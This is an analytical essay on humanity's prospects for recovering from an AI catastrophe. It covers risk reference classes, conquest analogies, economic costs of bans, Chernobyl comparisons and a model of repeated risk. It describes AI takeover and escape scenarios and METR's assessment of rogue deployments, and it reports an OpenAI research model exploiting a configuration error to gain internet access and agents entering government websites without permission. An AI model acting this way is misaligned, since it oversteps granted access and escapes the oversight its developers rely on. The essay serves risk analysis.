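People can lose political power and still live well. The English aristocracy lost most of its power in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries as industry created new fortunes, and many of its members went on living very comfortably. But they were still citizens, and the people who displaced them respected the same property laws. In a world run by AI systems, people's comfort might depend on arrangements they could no longer enforce or change. The harm would be their exposure to whatever happened next, which economic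 output doesn't measure.

Historical output figures can also hide a loss of control, since output in the Americas grew far beyond its old level under new owners. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking other measures, such as the share of GDP that comes from AI as distinct from human labour and ordinary capital. Nobody has long historical series for most such measures, so researchers couldn't compare an AI share of, say, 30 percent with figures from past societies that lost influence and got it back.

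### Reference classes for extinction and control

History can still help us estimate how likely such outcomes are. For each of six reference classes for the effects of superhuman AI, Freitas-Groff estimated the chance of human extinction, the share of humanity's resources that AI would control, or both. The table shows his weighted averages for the first fifty years.

| Reference class | What he counted | Chance of extinction | Share under AI control |
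|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Extinctions and loss of land after humans or invasive mammals arrived | 6.7% | 6% |
| Known extinction threats | Asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks and similar dangers | 0.005% | Not estimated |
| Earlier inventions | Inventions that could have looked dangerous, or likely to transform the world | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| AI systems so far | Deaths in recorded incidents, and work that machines could automate | 0.07% | 30.5% |
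| Governments and corporations | Their share of spending, jobs and assets | Not estimated | 20% |
| Defective products | Recalls of cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% | Not estimated |

The estimate based on species starts with the roughly half of large animal species that died out between 40,000 and 4,000 years ago, after people reached their part of the world. On its own, that loss would suggest a very high risk from a more intelligent newcomer. But Freitas-Groff argues that other clever species, such as chimpanzees, have not caused extinctions. Averaging the loss over all eight living species of great ape gives about 6 percent per species, and averaging it over all 450 primates gives 0.1 percent. He also included mammals that people brought to islands, where each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points.

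The result depends mostly on whether the calculation includes chimpanzees. They should be included if the danger comes from being somewhat more intelligent than neighbouring species. If it comes from being intelligent enough to build new tools and cooperate in large groups, humans are the only example, and the estimate goes back to about half. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that humans are both the special case and the most intelligent species, so superhuman AI could be more dangerous than these averages imply.

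The estimate based on inventions works differently, because no invention has killed everyone. He counted the inventions that observers might reasonably have feared and used a standard formula for events that haven't happened yet, 1 / (2 + 2*n*), where *n* is the number of cases. One of his counts gives 5 percent, which corresponds to nine kinds of invention. Another common formula, 1 / (*n* + 2), would give 9 percent for the same nine. With so little data, the answer depends heavily on the starting assumption. Freitas-Groff thinks this estimate is too high because it ignores humanity's long survival.

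He considers the AI incidents and product defects much less informative. Few incidents have killed anyone, and none of the statistical curves he fitted to them passed a goodness-of-fit test. The 30.5 percent share for AI is also odd. The individual forecasts behind it range from 52 to 69 percent, so their average can't be that low unless he applied some further discount.

Over all the classes, the chance of extinction within fifty years is 4 percent using an ordinary average and 0.03 percent using a geometric average. The few high figures dominate an ordinary average, while the tiny ones have more influence on a geometric average. For example, the ordinary average of 5 percent and 0.005 percent is 2.5 percent, while the geometric average is about 0.16 percent. For AI control, the two methods give 16 and 26 percent.

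Most of the figures for control are shares of resources, not probabilities of a takeover. A share of 20 percent could mean a one-in-five chance that AI ends up controlling everything, or near certainty that it controls a fifth. People could recover much more easily in the second case, because they would still hold most of the world's resources. The figures aren't estimates of catastrophe either, because Freitas-Groff points out that AI control could in theory increase what humanity achieves, for instance if the systems did what people wanted.

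Even so, he was surprised by how much more likely AI control appeared than extinction. He thinks a future in which people survive but AI confines them to Earth, by force or manipulation, could be ten times as likely as extinction. If he is right, a study of AI catastrophes based only on death tolls would miss most of the bad outcomes.

When animals have recovered from damage done by people, their recovery has usually depended on human decisions. Hunters reduced the American bison from tens of millions to around a thousand by the late 1880s. Several hundred thousand are alive today because people chose to breed them, mostly as livestock.

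### Conquest and colonisation

Conquered peoples are a closer comparison than animals because they could organise, negotiate and learn from their conquerors. Freitas-Groff considered using the disappearance of Indigenous peoples and languages as evidence, but left it out because much of it reflected assimilation rather than death. That makes sense for estimating extinction, but assimilation under someone else's rule is the kind of outcome that matters for loss of control.

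Small forces have sometimes taken over much larger societies. A few hundred Spaniards captured the Inca emperor in 1532, and within a few decades Spain ruled most of the Andes. The Spaniards had steel and horses, but they also arrived during an epidemic and a civil war and had local allies. People who fear an AI takeover argue that AI systems would not need to outnumber or outgun humanity if people were divided and some were willing to help.

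The long-run results of conquest have varied widely. European states ruled nearly all of Africa by 1914, and most of it was independent by the late 1960s. Britain left India in 1947 after almost two centuries. In Australia and most of the Americas, Indigenous peoples have not regained control of the land they lost. Disease and the number of settlers account for much of this difference. Another factor, as in China under the Manchus, was how much the rulers depended on the people they ruled. Britain governed some 300 million Indians with only about a thousand senior officials, so it needed Indian clerks, soldiers and taxpayers. When enough of them stopped cooperating, Britain was too exhausted by war to keep control. Settlers who farmed the land themselves needed little from the people they had displaced.

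The same distinction might apply to AI. As long as AI systems needed people to run power stations and make computer chips, people could bargain with them or refuse to work. That leverage would disappear if machines did those jobs. People would lose the same leverage gradually in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, so both routes to losing control involve losing it.

Losing control to AI systems would differ from conquest in some ways. Germs, which software doesn't carry, did much of the killing in the Americas. Conquerors were people with the same basic needs as the conquered, so they could marry into local families, adopt local customs and eventually share a state. AI systems might have no use for clean air or farmland. On the other hand, people are building these systems and can test them, train them and decide where to use them, whereas the Incas had no say in what kind of Spaniards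 arrived.

Famous examples also make conquest look easier than it was. Around the year 1000, Norse settlers in North America gave up after a few years, partly because the local people fought them. Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896. A fair reference class would have to include failed attempts, and nobody has made a full list of them.

### Why people might regain control

An AI system's attempt to escape control might fail or only partly succeed. The system might run on a company's computers for a few weeks before someone noticed, or take over a single network. The damage would be limited, and people would have a strong reason to prevent another such event.

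Repeated attempts could still add up. Freitas-Groff found that treating every new AI system as a separate source of risk raised his estimate of extinction risk 10- to 100-fold, although he calls the assumption that the risks are independent unrealistic. If 100 independent attempts each had a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63 percent. But people learn from failures. If each failed attempt halved the next one's chance of success, starting from 1 percent, the chance that any attempt ever succeeded would stay below 2 percent. The overall risk therefore depends heavily on whether defences improve faster than the systems they are meant to contain, and on whether people hear about the failures.

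AI systems also depend on physical equipment. Chips fail, power lines come down, and the factories that make advanced chips need thousands of specialised suppliers. An AI system that drove off the people maintaining all this would lose the support it needs to run, and the RAND study of extinction similarly noted that such a system would have to keep operating as society collapsed. This dependence is a strong reason to doubt a sudden takeover by software alone. That reason becomes weaker as companies automate factories and repairs, and it applies less to a system that pays or persuades people to keep working.

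Slow losses of control leave time to respond. Jedlička criticises the gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes things worse. In them, societies slide toward catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas real technologies have provoked strikes, protests, regulation and changes of government. He expects the future to branch or reverse in ways that a steady trend can't capture. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compared a new technology to an open door that people can decide not to walk through.

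Animal extinctions give some support to the idea that a gradual arrival is easier to survive than a sudden one. Freitas-Groff reports that 62 to 80 percent of large animal species died out in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly. In Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for much longer, the losses were 11 to 26 percent. Scientists still argue about how much a changing climate contributed to these extinctions.

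Time helps only if people use it while they still have influence. Strikes work because employers need workers, so a strike would achieve little once AI had replaced the workers. Jedlička's argument shows that people would probably resist a gradual loss of control, but it doesn't show that they would succeed. He also warns that resistance could itself do harm. Just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will, the expectation of powerful AI could set off severe social conflict before the technology arrived. The damage and recovery would then resemble those of past wars and upheavals much more closely than a loss of control to AI would.

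### What tests of current systems show

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, studied AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed the risk of a rogue deployment, in which agents run on their own without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it robust enough to survive a serious effort to shut it down. On that evidence, people could have recovered from an escape in early 2026.

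Later reviews dealt with more capable models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against human wishes. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and described its report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from the company's internal report, so they could not check its evidence independently.

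In November, METR, with access to much more of Anthropic's internal data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Faster research would leave people less time to learn from small failures, and any reassurance based on what the models can't yet do would become outdated sooner.

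## What would recovery after an AI catastrophe involve?

If people survived an AI catastrophe and were in control afterwards, either because AI had only helped people cause it or because AI systems had tried to take over and failed, they would have to restore food, power and government, as survivors of other disasters have done. They would also have to cope with losing a technology that much of their economy relied on, or decide whether to trust the AI systems that remained. If they later rebuilt advanced AI, they would face the same danger again.

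### Working without AI

When a war destroys machines, the surviving workers still know how to do their jobs. Losing AI could be worse, because people forget skills they leave to AI, and newcomers may never learn them.

Suppose AI has doubled an economy's output from 100 to 200 and then stops working everywhere. If people could still do everything they used to do, output would fall back to 100. If they had become a fifth less productive at half of that work, output would fall to about 89, which is 11 percent below its level before AI. That would be a 56 percent fall from the peak, as deep as the worst wartime collapses.

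Some evidence suggests that skills fade quickly. Four clinics in Poland introduced software that points out possible precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before, experienced doctors found at least one growth in 28 percent of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22 percent of the examinations they did without the software. The patients or the workload may also have changed, and the clinics did not test whether the doctors' skills came back.

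Newcomers may be a bigger problem. An experienced doctor can probably regain an old habit, but someone who relied on AI from the start may never have learned the skill. In a trial by researchers at Anthropic, 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those who had AI help later scored 50 percent on a quiz about it, compared with 67 percent for those who worked without help.

The loss of skills would therefore depend on how long people had relied on AI. If people work for 40 years and retire at a steady rate, half of those who learned a job before AI took it over will have retired after 20 years, and all of them after 40. A catastrophe in the first decade after AI took over would leave plenty of people who could teach the others.

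### Records, chips and surviving AI

Much of what survivors would need to relearn exists only in digital form. Solid-state drives, which store data as electric charge, may start losing it after a few years without power. Hard drives last longer, but after decades of disuse they often need specialist repair. MacAskill expects a blackout lasting many years to destroy almost all digital archives that nobody maintains. One of his readers replied that copying a few gigabytes of papers costs almost nothing, so people could keep moving them to newer devices. That would work as long as someone still had electricity and working computers. Paper and microfilm can last for centuries without electricity or computers.

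Knowledge that people carry in their heads is more likely to survive a catastrophe if more people share it. If a catastrophe killed 99 percent of people at random, a skill that 10 million people had would still have about 100,000 practitioners, while one that 1,000 people had would have about ten.

Chips would also run short. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips. A war in Taiwan could cut off the supply even if every data centre survived. If a tenth of the remaining AI chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, half would be gone within seven years and almost nine-tenths within twenty. People could reserve the working chips for the most valuable tasks, but they would have to rebuild one of the world's most complicated industries before those chips wore out.

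If AI systems survived, they could make rebuilding much faster than after any past disaster. They can't catch diseases and don't need farmland. A few copies could hold expertise in almost every field, so a shortage of skilled people like the one that ruined Egypt's irrigation works might never arise. They would help most after a pandemic that left power stations and data centres intact, especially if robots could do much of the physical work.

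AI systems would be much less useful after a failed takeover. Survivors would have to decide whether to rely on systems similar to the ones that had just attempted it, and they might refuse even if the remaining systems were safe.

### Could a ban cost more than the damage?

A ban on AI after a catastrophe could easily cost more than the damage that prompted it. Suppose a catastrophe cuts output to 30 percent below its old path, and the economy closes 5 percent of the remaining gap each year. After 40 years, output is about 4 percent below that path. Now suppose there is no damage, but a ban lowers growth from 3 to 2 percent a year. From about the fifteenth year, the ban reduces annual output by more than the damage would have, and after 40 years output is 32 percent below its old path. Such a ban could still be worthwhile if it prevented another catastrophe.

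Nuclear power after Chernobyl is the best-known case of a disaster that may have held back a technology. The reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded in April 1986. According to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*, about 20 new reactors a year started up in the 15 years before the accident, and five years after it, the average was four a year.

In a preliminary draft, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) compare the 34 countries that have ever built a nuclear plant. In 1985, 294 of the world's 363 reactors were in democracies, and the slowdown in new reactors after the 1986 Chernobyl accident was much larger there than elsewhere. They argue that competing industries took advantage of the public's fear. In the United States, members of Congress who received more money from fossil-fuel companies became more likely to vote against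 nuclear power after the accident, mainly when the vote was close. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions began giving more speeches against nuclear power, but not more about health in general.

This is evidence that lobbying strengthened the opposition, but it doesn't show how much of the slowdown lobbying caused. If the same thing happened after an AI disaster, the workers and firms that AI was replacing might have the most to gain from a ban.

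### What the nuclear slowdown cost

Makarin and colleagues estimate that the slowdown in nuclear plant construction after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, because countries burned more coal and other polluting fuels. They warn against taking the figure literally, and they could not estimate how many accidents the slowdown prevented. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* quotes their estimate that the world has 389 fewer nuclear plants because of Chernobyl.

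That number depends on the assumption that the building boom would have continued. The Spectator Australia reports that Europe's nuclear output doubled about every four years from 1965 to 1985, when it reached 638 terawatt-hours. If it had kept doubling at that pace, it would have reached about 20,000 terawatt-hours in 2005, more than the world generated from all sources that year, so the boom had to slow down even without an accident.

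Reactor construction had already begun to slow before the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Reactors take many years to build, so most of those that would have opened around 1990 had to be under construction before the accident. American utilities had cancelled dozens of orders by then. Scientific American also attributes the slowdown to high construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand. In 1974, American officials expected the country to need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016, but about 500 would have covered its average consumption.

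Even so, the reaction may have done more harm than the accident. Scientific American puts the accident's long-run toll at tens of thousands of cancer cases across Europe over 80 years. If there were 50,000 cases and each shortened a life by 20 years, the total would be 1 million years of life lost, an overestimate because many patients survive. If the reaction to Chernobyl caused only 1 percent of the loss that Makarin and colleagues estimate, it led to the loss of about 3 million years of life. This comparison leaves out any accidents the slowdown prevented.

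The slowdown also made the remaining plants more dangerous. Democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement dates because they had few new ones to replace them. According to Makarin and colleagues, older designs suffer serious core damage about 1,000 times per 100 million years of operation, compared with 3 to 60 times for newer ones. A ban on training new AI models could have a similar effect if companies kept using old models with weaker safeguards.

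World nuclear capacity kept rising after Chernobyl, but more slowly (GZERO Media, 2026). The Kennan Institute observes that countries closer to the disaster seem to have been less deterred by it, and that Ukraine gets more than half of its electricity from nuclear plants. Ukraine's parliament banned new reactors in 1990 but lifted the ban three years later, when the country was short of energy. Ukraine lacked the other sources of power that allowed some countries to give up reactors. The Chernobyl plant kept producing electricity until 2000.

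Survivors of an AI catastrophe might be in Ukraine's position if they needed AI to rebuild. But a reactor can harm only a region, and if people believed that AI could kill everyone, they might support a much stricter ban than fear of radiation produced. That ban would be harder to enforce, because software is easier to copy and hide than a nuclear power station. If only some countries banned AI, the work might also move elsewhere, as nuclear construction moved to China.

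MacAskill describes a more extreme possibility, in which people ban advanced AI out of fear while birth rates stay low. Over centuries, the population shrinks until it can no longer sustain industries such as chipmaking, and civilisation regresses without any single disaster. One reader doubted that the population would shrink for that long, because groups that have more children would eventually make up most of it.

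### A pause of eleven days

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The company also disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without permission. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). A week into the pause, it delayed the release of a new model.

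OpenAI resumed training with the internet blocked on 1 October, eleven days after training stopped, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the safeguards the company now uses, which include isolating models during research.

OpenAI's pause of some work in August shows that a company can stop and restart its most advanced work within two weeks, but it is weak evidence about what would happen after a catastrophe. The incident caused no known disaster, and only OpenAI stopped. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that its rival Anthropic thought its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. OpenAI also decided for itself when to start again. After a real catastrophe, voters and governments would probably make that decision, and they might find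 a ban harder to lift than OpenAI found its own pause.

Agreed rules for when to stop and restart AI development could prevent both a hasty restart and an indefinite ban. OpenAI says it will push for compatible international approaches to deciding when to slow or stop it.

### Facing the danger again

If survivors rebuilt advanced AI, they would have to get through its most dangerous period a second time. MacAskill calls this added danger "Sisyphus risk" and has a simple model of it.

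Let *p* be the chance that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential, the first time it goes through this period. Let *q* be the chance that, if it avoids one, it then suffers a catastrophe that sets its technology back at least 100 years. If going through the period again is as dangerous as the first time, the possibility of such a setback adds (1 − *p*) × *q* × *p* to the risk of existential catastrophe.

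MacAskill sets *p* at 17 percent, the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of the total risk this century, and assumes *q* is 10 percent. Humanity then has an 83 percent chance of getting through the first time, a 10 percent chance of then suffering a setback, and a 17 percent chance of failing the second time. Multiplying these gives 1.4 percent, which raises the total risk from 17 to 18.4 percent.

Humanity could suffer repeated setbacks. Let *E* be the chance that it eventually fails. It fails on this attempt with probability *p*. With probability (1 − *p*)*q*, it survives but suffers a setback and starts again with the same chance *E* of eventual failure. So *E* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*qE*, which rearranges to *E* = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*q*).

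| Chance of a setback after each success | Total risk with at most one setback | Total risk with repeated setbacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.4% | 18.5% |
| 30% | 21.2% | 22.6% |
| 50% | 24.1% | 29.1% |
| 90% | 29.7% | 67.2% |

Repeated setbacks add little to the total risk unless each one is fairly likely. At MacAskill's starting figures, lowering *p* by one percentage point reduces the total risk about six times as much as lowering *q* by one point. Counting setbacks changes the risk estimate more for dangers that rarely kill everyone. Ord puts the direct existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1 percent. If a nuclear war had a 5 percent chance of causing a setback, and the second attempt had a 10 percent chance of failure, that would add another 0.5 percentage points of existential risk.

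### How sound is the model?

The algebra is correct, but the inputs are guesses, and MacAskill published the model as a draft to collect comments. He said he had used AI for as much of the writing as he could and had gone from idea to draft in about a day. One reader pointed out that he had defined the first attempt as lasting until the world was secure, although his argument works only if it ends once people know how to make superintelligent AI safe. MacAskill agreed and said that shifting definitions were a common fault in AI-written text.

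The model also assumes that the setback comes after humanity has learned to build advanced AI safely. An earlier catastrophe would delay the first attempt without adding another. The delay can still be dangerous if weapons remain. For example, at a 0.2 percent yearly chance of collapse, ten more years would add about 2 percentage points of risk. Several readers thought the 100-year threshold was too high, since a ten-year setback might make people repeat much of the dangerous period.

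MacAskill expects the second attempt to be more dangerous. He thinks today's society is handling AI unusually well compared with how other possible societies would have, so a rebuilt one would probably do worse. In his example, the first attempt has a 5 percent risk and the second 20 percent. With a 10 percent chance of a setback, the added risk is about 2 points, or 40 percent of the original risk. *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013) gives another reason for pessimism. Catastrophes make war more likely, and war drives countries to develop weapons quickly and take more risks, as in the race to build the atomic bomb. The essay also argues that conflict would force survivors to regain technology but not democracy.

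There are also reasons to expect the second attempt to be safer. Survivors would know that advanced AI was possible and what had gone wrong. They would have strong financial reasons to recover old research, because it would show them which ideas were worth pursuing. But MacAskill thinks most knowledge of AI safety would be lost, because few people have it and nearly all the records are digital. Some readers replied that people would try hard to preserve their best AI systems, and that those systems could help with the effort. Others thought that anyone able to rebuild advanced AI would probably rediscover the safety methods too, because building AI and making it safe involve similar techniques.

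The most important objection is that the 17 percent may mostly reflect ignorance about whether making AI safe is easy or hard, rather than a gamble repeated with each attempt. If so, surviving once is evidence that it is easy, and the second attempt should be less risky. Suppose it is equally likely that each attempt carries a 4 percent risk or a 30 percent risk. The average is 17 percent, but after one success the risk of the next attempt falls to 15 percent, and the added risk falls from 1.4 to 1.2 points. If the risk were certain to be either 0 or 100 percent, a success would prove that it was 0, and a setback would add no AI risk.

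MacAskill accepted this point. He replied that engineered pandemics are more like a repeated gamble, so they would account for more of the danger the second time.

### How much does a delay cost?

Economists usually judge recovery against the path output was on before the catastrophe, but that path would be hard to estimate if AI were speeding up growth. If a catastrophe or a ban stopped all growth for a while and growth then resumed at its earlier rate, output would be below the old path by the amounts in the table.

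| Length of the delay | Growth of 2% a year | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 0.06% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 1 year | 2% | 9% | 17% |
| 5 years | 9% | 38% | 60% |
| 20 years | 33% | 85% | 97% |

World output is growing by less than 3 percent a year, so the last two columns are hypothetical. At 20 percent growth, a five-year delay would leave a larger gap than most wars have. But nobody would be poorer than before the delay, and it wouldn't count as an economic disaster because output would never have fallen.

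The gap would also shrink if fast growth eventually ended. Suppose AI raises growth to 20 percent a year until output reaches some limit set by resources or technology, and growth then returns to 2 percent. An economy delayed by five years would reach the same limit five years later. Once it and the undelayed economy were both growing at 2 percent, the gap would be 9 percent. A 60 percent loss would be permanent only if fast growth lasted indefinitely or the delay lowered the limit.

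The bigger difficulty is that nobody would know how fast the economy would have grown without the catastrophe. Suppose output is 100 before the catastrophe and is back at 100 ten years later. Output is then 18 percent below its old path if it would otherwise have grown 2 percent a year, and 84 percent below if it would have grown 20 percent a year. Extending the earlier trend wouldn't settle which path is right if growth was speeding up when the catastrophe struck.

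If the same AI systems caused both the fast growth and the catastrophe, people could not have had that growth without the danger, so the old path might not have been available in any case. Economists face a milder version of this problem when a credit boom ends in a banking crisis. A slower path with safer AI might be a fairer comparison for judging the recovery, but economists would have to guess how much slower it would have been.
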